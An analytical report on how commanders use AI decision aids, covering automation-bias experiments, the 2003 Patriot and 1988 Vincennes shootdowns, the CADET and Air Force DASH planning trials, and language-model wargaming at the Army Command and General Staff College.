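Some participants in a study for the Australian Army Research Centre may have ignored the decision aid entirely. The experimenters recorded what people did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, rather than surveying them. They warn against assuming that people always consider a decision aid's data. If commanders ignore the aid, improving its accuracy won't improve their decisions.

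The American and Israeli results are compatible. The cadets were also fairly resistant, following wrong advice in about 8% of cases. The stakes differed too, since the Israeli soldiers decided whether to approve a strike, while the cadets only labeled a picture.

### Wrong recommendations and wrong information

A decision aid can organize information or recommend an action, and the harm from errors differs between the two. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested this in a 2007 experiment in which 18 participants paired enemy targets with friendly units in a simulated command task. One version of the software only organized the relevant information. Three others recommended pairings. Each was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another.

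Reliable advice of any kind made decisions faster. When the software was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more if it gave recommendations than if it gave information. When it was wrong more often, errors in either recommendations or information did harm.

Suppose the software shows a Red team near the clinic when it is really at the waterworks. A commander who sees only the position still has to compare it with other reports before choosing where to send the reserve, and may notice that a sentry has just seen the team at the waterworks. If the screen shows "Send the reserve north," the commander can accept the recommendation without checking the position it is based on. People are more likely to skip that check when the software is usually right, which may be why the difference appeared at 80% and not at 60%.

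Eighteen people is a small group, but later work supports parts of the finding:

- Professionals are vulnerable too, as the pilots diverting from Hamburg showed. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable software than without it, but did significantly worse when the software was imperfect.
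- People can partly tell good advice from bad. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's choice of maneuver 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong.
- Effort discourages checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

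However, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people in a simulated task with uncrewed vehicles decided more slowly and less accurately without recommendations. Extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The benefit of removing recommendations therefore depends on how often they are wrong and how much damage a wrong one does.

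For example, suppose a commander chooses correctly 75% of the time with information alone, 95% of the time with a correct recommendation, and 40% of the time with a wrong one. Recommendations then improve the commander's overall accuracy if more than about 64% of them are right, since 0.64 × 95 + 0.36 × 40 is about 75. But if following a wrong recommendation could lose the whole company, the commander might still prefer information alone.

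Wrong advice can also lead fewer people to check it. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists made the equivalent mistakes, and they talked less before deciding. Conversation did not always help commanders in RAID and MDC2, but a crew that stops talking loses the chance to hear from a member who has noticed the error.

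### Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Over-reliance and under-use have both killed people. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defense systems with very similar functions. Each tracks aircraft and missiles, labels them as friendly or hostile, and can fire with or without a person's approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares a failure of each system.

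| | Patriot, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system indicated | Friendly aircraft were threats | A civilian aircraft was climbing |
| What the crew did | Accepted the label | Reported a military aircraft descending |
| What the service encouraged | Fast, automatic operation | Human judgment over automatic labels |
| Deaths | 3 | Nearly 300 |

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft that the system's software had misidentified. The system's equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft also failed. In some of the incidents that year, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to approve each shot, and that person confirmed the wrong label.

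The crews relied too heavily on the label partly because the Army had taught them to. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that training consisted of rote drills rather than practice in judgment. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays and software unsuited to the mission.

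The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before. The ship's AEGIS system showed the airliner correctly, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter coming to attack them.

It is unclear whether the crew distrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the correct output, while the more cautious account in the 2024 comparison is that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. Either would be under-use, but the remedies differ. A crew that distrusts a display needs evidence that it is reliable, whereas one that expects an attack and misreads the display, like the MDC2 commanders who clung to a first belief, needs something that makes the contradiction hard to miss, such as an alert reading "Aircraft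 is climbing."

The two cases can't show how much the services' policies mattered, because the crews also differed in stress, equipment and the threats they faced. Some of the evidence of the Navy's skepticism is a warning in a 1991 training manual that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft can fail. The Navy wrote the manual three years after the shootdown, so it can't have influenced the crew.

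### Seconds and pauses

An air-defense crew may have to decide whether to fire before it can check anything. Suppose a "hostile missile" label is right 90% of the time and otherwise marks a friendly aircraft. Checking the label takes 20 seconds and always reveals the truth, but 15% of real missiles get through during the delay. Firing at once would shoot down a friendly aircraft in 10% of cases, while checking first would let a missile through in 13.5% (0.9 × 15%). If the two outcomes are equally bad, firing at once is the better choice.

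The answer changes if the label is right only half the time, because firing at once then leads to disaster in 50% of cases and checking in 7.5%. Even accurate software can produce labels this poor when real threats are rare. If it mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, and 10,000 friendly flights pass for every 10 real missiles, it will issue 10 false labels along with the 10 true ones. An operator who knows only that the software is "99.9% accurate" on friendly aircraft would not expect half of its missile labels to be wrong.

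While the battle is paused, a commander can check the AI's advice without losing time in the fight by comparing the new forecast with the previous one, asking a platoon leader what the troops have seen, or looking for the reports behind a recommendation. Blindly following advice is therefore less excusable at a pause than in an air-defense post, and a low rate of over-reliance in a paused wargame is weak evidence of what the same commander would do with 20 seconds to decide. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, so their time pressure was closer to that of the Patriot crews than to that of RAID's commanders.

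A pause protects less against under-use than against over-reliance, because a commander with time to think can also come up with more reasons to dismiss an unwelcome forecast.

Whether the wait comes before or after the advice also matters. Srinivasan and Thomason had people answer science questions with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each one. When trust was high, they showed the advice and made people wait 10 seconds before deciding, which reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, they delayed the advice by 10 seconds with a message saying that the AI was thinking, which did not noticeably reduce under-use. RAID's two-minute wait came before the advice, so it resembled the message more than the forced pause. A pause meant to encourage checking should fall at least partly after the advice appears.

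### Training

The gap between cadets and the public is encouraging, but training may not have caused it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were better at the task before they saw any advice. They also took the survey three years later than the public, when AI was far more familiar. Researchers could test the effect of training by teaching half of a class about the machine's errors before the experiment and the other half afterward.

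The content of training probably matters more than the amount. If the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found reflects learning, a short introduction to AI could increase reliance before deeper knowledge reduces it. Early experience also strongly shapes how people use a system later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, which used a targeting task much like Rovira's, participants saw 50 correct recommendations before the software started to make mistakes on 20% of trials. The experimenters had told them it was not perfectly reliable, but until then they had never seen it fail. Soldiers are in the same position after a demonstration that shows only the machine's successes.

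Commanders could practice with recorded battles in which the software is sometimes wrong, and learn the result after each decision. They would need to see right advice that looked odd as well as wrong advice that looked sensible, because a course made up only of the software's mistakes might teach them to reject all its advice.

### Stated reliability

Telling people how good the machine is can change their behavior, as it did with the cadets. But in the nine-country study, information about testing affected people who already trusted AI much more than people with little trust in it, who acted on their general opinion instead.

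The evidence for showing a confidence figure with each recommendation is disappointing, though such a figure seems more useful than a general description because a commander could use it to decide which advice to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment, designed with advice from the Australian defense department, in which people chose between two plans for uncrewed vehicles. The software recommended the better plan 75% of the time. Showing its confidence did not help people use its advice more accurately. Raees and Papangelis also list showing an AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect.

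People may struggle to use a machine's confidence figures because they have to compare them with their own confidence. If the machine gives a 70% chance that the attack will come from the market, a commander should lean toward that prediction if they are 60% sure of another direction, but not if they are 90% sure. This comparison works only if both figures are accurate, and the MDC2 commanders were overconfident.

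High reliability can encourage over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed more wrong advice from software that was consistently accurate than from software whose accuracy varied. An aid that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy will make fewer errors, but commanders may catch a smaller share of them. If they catch half of the errors at 80% and a tenth at 95%, the errors they miss fall from 10 per 100 decisions to 4.5. The improvement is still worthwhile, but missed errors fall by 55% while the aid's own errors fall by 75%.

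### Interface design

Explanations help in some experiments but not in others. In the vehicle task with the 75% reliable software, showing how the software reached its recommendation improved people's use of it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who saw more of the aid's reasoning followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who saw less. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanation protected them.

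The results may be mixed partly because explanations make both right and wrong recommendations more persuasive. That would help people who trust the machine too little and harm those who trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

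The experimenters then matched the explanation to the person's trust. People with low trust saw reasons the advice might be right, which reduced under-use. People with high trust saw reasons it might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance. Both changes made final decisions more accurate and generally worked better than showing the same kind of explanation every time.

This procedure would be difficult to repeat in a battle. Participants learned the right answer after every question and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. A commander may not know for half an hour whether a forecast was right, and may never know whether a rejected recommendation would have worked. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from behavior alone, without much success. But a commander could give a rating in a few seconds at a scheduled pause.

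Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that help, along with designs that make people think before accepting advice, such as by asking them for a first decision. Only a few experiments support each measure, and 20 of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise. A commander could get a second opinion from a staff officer who has not seen the machine's forecast, which would also avoid the problem of everyone looking at the same screen.

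All these designs assume the commander can disagree. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that organizations regularly review their rules for using automated systems, because rules can build in over-reliance even when the screen works well. The Army's default to automatic mode built it in for Patriot crews. A wargame that requires commanders to follow the software's recommendations, as RAID's did, would also give them practice in deferring to it.

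## Machine-made plans graded against human ones: CADET and the Air Force's DASH experiments

RAID's experimenters judged the software partly by how well commanders fought when using it. Grading the plan itself is quicker and cheaper because nobody has to play the battle. Researchers working for the US Army graded plans from a planning tool around 2000, and the US Air Force did the same with AI tools in 2025. Both found that the software planned much faster than people. It is less certain that its plans were as good, and a good plan only helps if the commander picks it.

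### CADET

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) took over step four of the Army's planning process, in which a staff plays out each plan. The commander still supplied the idea, as a sketch and a short statement containing 2 to 20 broad tasks. According to Kott and colleagues, CADET broke these into as many as 500 detailed actions, with units, routes, timings and expected losses. It added the enemy's likely reactions and friendly counteractions. It stopped there because another round produced more detail without helping planners.

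All this took about 20 seconds on a laptop. A planner then spent 5 to 30 minutes editing the result, while a staff needed two to eight hours to do the work by hand.

CADET did not resolve every conflict it found. If a battalion could not reach a bridge in time, the software finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. Its developers chose this approach because planners often knew a workaround or were willing to accept the risk.

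To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, with their sketches and the synchronization matrices that staffs had written by hand. They ran CADET on the same sketches, and a retired officer changed or deleted 2 to 3% of its entries. They made two versions of every plan, one in a tidy machine style and one in a human style with inconsistent terms and spelling errors, so that judges could not recognize the software's work by its appearance.

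Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels on active duty, each graded four of the 20 versions. They did not know how each plan was made, and none of them saw two versions from the same scenario. The scale ran from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning typical Army work.

| | Human style | Machine style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans by staffs | 3.9 | about 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Plans by CADET | about 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

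The two approximate figures are calculated from the others, assuming judges saw both styles equally often. By these figures, a tidy layout raised the average grade by about 0.7 points and a human author raised it by 0.2, though either difference could be due to chance.

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved time without any loss of quality, but the test was too small to establish that. Grades had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the 36 gradings split evenly between staffs and CADET, the standard error of the difference is

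2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 0.67 points.

CADET's true average could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5 points below the staffs' to 1 point above it.

The time saved also depends on whether one counts person-hours or elapsed time. A plan took about 0.4 person-hours with CADET and 16 with a staff, a factor of 40, but much of that difference comes from using one planner instead of four or five. A commander's wait for the plan would have fallen from three or four hours to 22 minutes, a factor of 8 to 11. The staff times are estimates by people who had seen similar exercises, and the CADET times exclude the time spent entering the sketch.

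Users had trouble following CADET's matrices, even though the layout was familiar. Kott and colleagues suggest that a synchronization matrix works as shorthand for one's own thinking but is a poor way to present someone else's. Officers who spend four hours building a plan learn why each unit moves when it does, and can answer the commander's questions. A planner with CADET has to learn this from the finished plan, in the same 20 minutes meant for catching its mistakes.

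In a separate trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, a team of eight officers planned by hand and another team of eight used CADET with other decision aids. The second team was much faster, and its plans were of similar quality. Observers had worried that the software would make plans formulaic, but they saw no sign of this. Only one team used each method, so differences in the officers' abilities could explain any gap between the teams or hide an effect of the tools.

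### DASH 1 and DASH 2

The Air Force calls its experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The service had divided command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each 2025 experiment focused on one. Software teams spent two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers then tried the tools in a simulation.

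DASH 1, in April 2025, tested software for working out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote the software. American and Canadian battle managers played one scenario without help, then a similar one with the tools. Average decision time fell sevenfold, according to an official account, Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided crews and produced three times as many valid solutions, so it produced at most 1.5 times as many per problem. It made errors about as often as people did.

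Because the tools always came second, some of the gain may have come from practice. RAID's experimenters had avoided this by giving commanders the software first in some pairs of games and the staff first in others.

DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best weapon for an identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and the crews could call on Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber units as well as aircraft. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team running the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many. Tools from two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

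Major General Robert Claude gave different figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is 120 times faster for the whole set and 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund's figure of 16 may include steps besides the computing, but neither officer explains the difference.

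Ohlund said the software's error rate was similar to people's, while Claude warned that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both can be right if people's plans were often flawed too. The software's mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software proposing an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. He blamed the mistakes on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. Henley's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that a single correction to one company's tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

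An experienced crew might catch the infrared weapon. But one battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, and that the tools were valuable because they suggested things he wouldn't have thought of. The software helps crews most with subjects they know least about, where they are also least able to notice its mistakes. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command software, wants to start with uses narrow enough that people have a good sense of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

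### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

In DASH 3, in September 2025, the tools had to generate whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and that 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

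Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The experimenters deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare.
- Some participants were junior. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
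- Real performance data are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified substitutes, which were unfamiliar to the crews.
- Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents. The developers of the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use, while the people had to remember what they had read.

These conditions made the crews look worse than they would on a familiar mission with their usual equipment. But a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and junior staff, so the comparison is still relevant. Data preparation would change most, because a company can tidy 20 pages before an experiment, while battle reports arrive late, in different formats, and sometimes contradict each other.

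The comparison also sets the best of seven teams' tools against people in general. If all seven tools produced valid plans 90% of the time, and graders checked 30 plans from each, luck alone would raise the best score to about 97% on average. That wouldn't explain the gap between the software and the crews, but it would mean that a buyer should expect the winning tool to do worse next time. Neither account reports the results of the other tools, some of which may have done worse than the crews. Both also omit how many plans the graders checked and whether the graders, unlike CADET's judges, knew which plans came from software.

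DASH 3 is also only weak evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one involving the infrared weapon, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. Even if each step were right 97% of the time, all 13 would be right only 67% of the time (0.97^13) if nobody caught the errors in between.

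The Air Force began linking the three functions from DASH 1, 2 and 3 in a May 2026 experiment. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley reports one captain's account that the crew could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task had taken a week earlier. By then, the crew had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled those of 2025.

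### Three hundred options for each problem

In the 2005 RAID games, commanders waited an average of two minutes for an update. With the DASH tools, the wait almost disappears, and reading the solutions takes longer than generating them. The 6,000 solutions to 20 problems average 300 per problem, so a crew that spent the whole hour reading would have three minutes for each problem and 0.6 seconds for each solution.

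Software that is as accurate as people but produces far more options also produces far more invalid ones. For example, if it produces 300 options and 70% are valid, 90 are invalid.

A commander who needs one sound plan rarely needs 300 to choose from. Suppose checking an option takes a minute and always shows whether it is valid. If each option has an independent 70% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of three is valid is

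1 − 0.3³ = 97%.

Three minutes is therefore nearly always enough, but the calculation fails if the options share a flaw. If the software has overlooked the clouds, the first three options may all rely on infrared weapons, and the next 20 may too. A commander is better off with three options based on different ideas than with hundreds of variants of one idea, such as the 300 combinations of ten aircraft, six weapons and five attack times.

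A long list can help by including a choice the crew would have overlooked, such as using a satellite instead of sending a reconnaissance aircraft into danger. Ohlund also argues that exploring many plans keeps options open as the situation changes. If Red destroys the aircraft in the chosen plan, the software already has alternatives. But it can keep those in memory without showing them all on the screen.

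*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes software that can search for better plans during a battle and either present a finished analysis or show results as it finds them. The paper leaves for future research how best to group those results for the commander.

### Ranking the options

The DASH 2 tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the current situation, and often included reasons. Ranking makes a list of 300 usable, but a crew that looks only at the top five lets the software filter out the other 295.

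To rank plans, software has to put a value on things that commanders normally weigh themselves. For example, it might score each of three plans for defending the police station as the percentage chance of holding the station minus a penalty for each expected casualty.

| | Chance of holding | Expected casualties | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 5 | Score, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
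| Plan A | 90% | 8 | 82 | 50 | 10 |
| Plan B | 80% | 4 | 76 | 60 | 40 |
| Plan C | 60% | 1 | 59 | 55 | 50 |

Each plan ranks first under one of the penalties. A commander who sees only the top-ranked plan accepts the judgment of whoever set the penalty, possibly a programmer working months earlier. If commanders could change the penalty and see how the ranking changes, they would make that judgment themselves and could tell when the choice is close.

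The top-ranked plan also tends to be one that the software has overrated. Suppose 300 plans are each worth 60 points, and the software's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the top plan will appear to be worth about 74 points, compared with about 64 if there were only three plans. Systematic errors can be worse, because a program that ignores clouds will favor infrared weapons even on cloudy days, when they don't work. So even if 90% of a tool's plans are valid, the rate could be lower among the few that anyone reads.

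In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a person "in the loop," who helps create the decision, from a person "on the loop," who makes the final choice after the computer has made recommendations and ranked them by priority. Both approve the plan, but the person on the loop never sees most of what the computer set aside.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes handing still more of the comparison to software. An AI wargame would compare the candidate plans by chance of success, expected damage and reliability, then recommend the best one. The software would also explain how it reached each result and at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage. In the Army's process, the staff makes this comparison, and the commander may have analyzed the mission separately. With the AI wargame,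 the same system could write the plans, test them and recommend one, so a mistaken assumption about Red could pass through all three stages unnoticed.

### Leaving the commander a short list

Narrowing the choices can improve decisions if the software leaves the right number. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. An AI scored every available action from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Players could choose only actions that scored within a certain distance of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. If four actions scored 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0, a distance of 0.1 would leave two choices and 0.5 would leave three.

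Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it and slightly more than 2% better than the AI alone, so the AI accounted for most of the improvement. Unlike most decision aids, this one did not let players ignore its advice. That kept them from rejecting all the actions the AI rated highest out of misplaced confidence, but it also kept them from overruling the AI when it had left out the best action. A commander who has just heard from a sentry at the clinic would need to be able to overrule it.

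Leaving only one choice has a different drawback. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six actions, and the AI left one, two, four or all six available. The correct action was always among them, so people with one choice could not choose wrongly and were the most accurate. But they felt less in control and found the work less meaningful than people with two or more choices, and the effect grew over the ten emergencies.

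If the AI had sometimes been wrong, people given a single choice could not have corrected it. They might also have stopped looking for mistakes, although the experiment did not test that. Two real alternatives would at least let a commander compare them, and people with two choices felt more in control than those with one.

### The plan, the choice and the battle

An experiment with a planning tool can measure the quality of the machine's plans, the quality of the commander's choice, or the result of the battle. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

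| | Quality of the plans or advice | Quality of the choice | Result of the battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET | Judges graded the plans blind | Not measured | No battle |
| DASH 1, 2 and 3 | Valid plans or errors, compared with people's | No published figures | No published figures |
| RAID in 2005 | Accuracy of the forecasts | Limited by the rule to follow advice | Scored |
| West Point cadets | Set by the experimenters | Measured | No battle |

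The DASH 3 figures show why the commander's choice matters. Suppose a crew produces three plans and each has an independent 48% chance of being valid. A commander who picks one at random gets a valid plan 48% of the time. A commander who can always recognize a valid plan gets one whenever the set contains one, which is

1 − 0.52³ = 86% of the time.

With three plans from a tool that is right 97% of the time, a commander who can't judge plans would succeed 97% of the time, and one who can would succeed almost always. The tool therefore adds 49 percentage points for the first commander and about 14 for the second. The published DASH results compare the share of valid plans, which gives only the larger figure.

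The advantage could also shrink because a commander given machine-made plans doesn't start out knowing where each one is weak, as officers who made the three plans themselves would. If people get worse at recognizing valid plans as they do less of the planning, a tool that is right 70% of the time could leave them worse off than their own crew's plans did.

To measure how well crews choose, experimenters could ask blind graders to score every option a crew saw, then compare the crew's pick with the best option and the average. Suppose one tool's options average 70 points, the best scores 90, and crews pick options worth 75 on average. Their choices gain only 5 of the 20 points available above the average. Another tool's options might average 60, with the same best score of 90, but a clearer display could help crews pick options worth 80. The second tool would then lead to better decisions,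 even though its plans are worse on average.

Even a well-chosen plan can lose the battle if units arrive late or Red does something unexpected. In RAID, forecasts that were twice as accurate as the staff's came with scores only about 3 points higher. To find out how much the choice of plan matters, experimenters could replay a simulated battle with the options the commander rejected. If Red's players fought each version without knowing which plan Blue had chosen, experimenters could compare the scores to see whether the commander's plan was better than the software's top recommendation.

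The Air Force's latest DASH experiment makes such measures more necessary. During the two-week event, which the Air Force reported in September 2026, a crew led by a Space Force member worked on problems that included mid-scenario changes to the rules of engagement. Software showed the crew and developers how each trial had gone, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, but the article gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require people to weigh trade-offs. Several plans may be valid for such a problem, so counting the valid ones won't show whether the commander chose well among them.

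## Language-model planning aids in staff exercises and in war

The DASH tools turned a prepared problem into a list of plans. A planner using a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually works in smaller steps, asking a question, reading the answer and asking another.

### A question, an answer and a follow-up

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe how the Army's experimental planner works:

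1. The developers give the model excerpts from Army doctrine and rules for its answers.
2. A commander or staff officer enters the objective, the terrain and the position of every known unit on both sides.
3. Within seconds, the model returns several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch.
4. The user picks one and types a correction, such as "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The model rewrites the plan, and the user can correct it again.
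5. Once the user approves a plan, the software runs it through a simulation several times and reports the score and losses.

The whole exchange takes a few minutes. Nearly every update is made on request, as with the click in RAID. RAID read unit positions straight from the simulation and could not use a sentry's radio call. A language model can use the call as soon as someone types it in, but without a live feed it has only what people have entered. If a planner enters Red's positions at minute 0 and asks a follow-up question at minute 20 without updating them, the answer arrives in seconds but is based on positions that are 20 minutes old.

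Other systems track the battle themselves. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes hypothetical planning software that runs continuously, revises the expected result of each course of action as reports arrive, and proposes changes. The paper illustrates the idea with fictional soldiers and reports no test results. The Pentagon launched a similar system, Agent Network, in June 2026. According to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. Such a system can alert commanders to things they wouldn't have known to ask about, but it can also interrupt them with false alarms.

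When a language model's answer looks wrong, its most useful feature is that staff can ask it to explain. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes an exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College, a school for mid-career officers, in which a model estimated the result of each turn. In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the friendly force would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The answer attributed the estimate to air and artillery support, which the officers had unknowingly assumed would have little effect. They then reran the turn with weaker support.

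| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

According to the officers' account, this proved the model's logic sound. The reruns show that the estimate depended on the support, as the explanation implied, but not that 75% was realistic. A difference of 5 points could also be random, since a language model's answers vary between runs.

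The level of detail in the prompt also affected the results. When the staff listed every friendly action in detail, the results consistently favored the friendly force. A shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks gave results that the staff found more realistic. A commander who sees only the results can't tell which kind of prompt produced them.

### Nine turns in under three hours

On November 12, 2025, 32 officers at the same college used a language model to test plans for a fictional campaign in the Indo-Pacific. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by two instructors and four students, describes the event. It was the kind of wargame used in step four of the Army's planning process, except that the model worked out Red's reaction and both sides' losses. There was no live Red commander trying to win.

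The officers worked in two staff groups of 16 and had spent three days developing the plans. In each turn, they entered every unit's location, task and purpose in a synchronization matrix, and an operator sent the rows to the model with a short prompt. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words covering what had happened, the likely losses, new positions, remaining supplies, the intelligence gained, and what the commander should try to find out next. The officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the result, ask for recalculations and make corrections.

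A typical reader needs three to five minutes for a text of that length, so the officers must have read it before the meeting, divided it among themselves or skipped parts. A whole turn took 15 to 25 minutes, and because the model was fast, most of that time went to human work.

Officers checking the model's output raised Red's lethality when the model underestimated the size of missile salvos, and stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. When the conversation became too long for the model's memory, they had to restate the situation. In the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had not noticed.

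The most reliable measurement is the number of turns completed. The officers with AI completed nine in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. The authors call this a fivefold increase, but nine is the total for both groups of officers with AI. If the groups played separately, each finished only four or five turns. If they played together, 32 officers are being compared with manual teams whose size the authors don't give.

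They also equate the nine turns with 900 manual ones, because the model ran hundreds of random trials within each turn. Those trials show how luck might change the result of one decision, but they don't give the officers hundreds more decisions to make.

Participants with AI reportedly identified 40% more risks and alternative branches of the plan than those without, but the account doesn't explain how these were counted. Since the AI group completed nine turns and the other group two, it would have found about a third as many per turn, perhaps because the first turns reveal the most obvious risks. Senior observers judged the final plans comparable to the work of experienced headquarters, but the account mentions no blind grading like CADET's. The model that evaluated the plans could also have favored a bad one, and there was no live opponent to expose its flaws.

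### A brigade staff that wrote its own plan

Three captains from the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division described for the Modern War Institute how they used AI during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They used it at almost every planning step except the one that DASH 3 tested. The brigade's staff produced three complete orders during the rotation, each in about 23 hours.

For one order, the lead planner stood at a map and described the operation aloud for 20 minutes while software transcribed it. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. AI also drafted the timelines and synchronization tools that go with an order. A staff has to keep all these documents consistent whenever a plan changes, and the captains say that handing this work to AI left more time to assess the plan.

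The brigade's executive officer also had an AI tool generate hard questions about the plan and took them to a staff meeting. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. A question like this can expose a gap without recommending an answer that the staff might follow blindly, and a bad question wastes only a minute or two.

The planner never asked AI for a course of action and instead worked with the commander and the operations officer to develop each one by hand. The captains give two reasons. First, this step requires tactical imagination, knowledge of the terrain and the enemy, and a sense of how much risk the commander will accept. Second, an officer has to answer for the plan and cannot delegate that responsibility to a machine.

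The second reason would still apply if the software became much better than people. The first depends on how good the software is, which the rotation could not test because nobody asked the software for a plan. Given carefully prepared data, the best DASH 3 tool produced valid plans twice as often as its human competitors.

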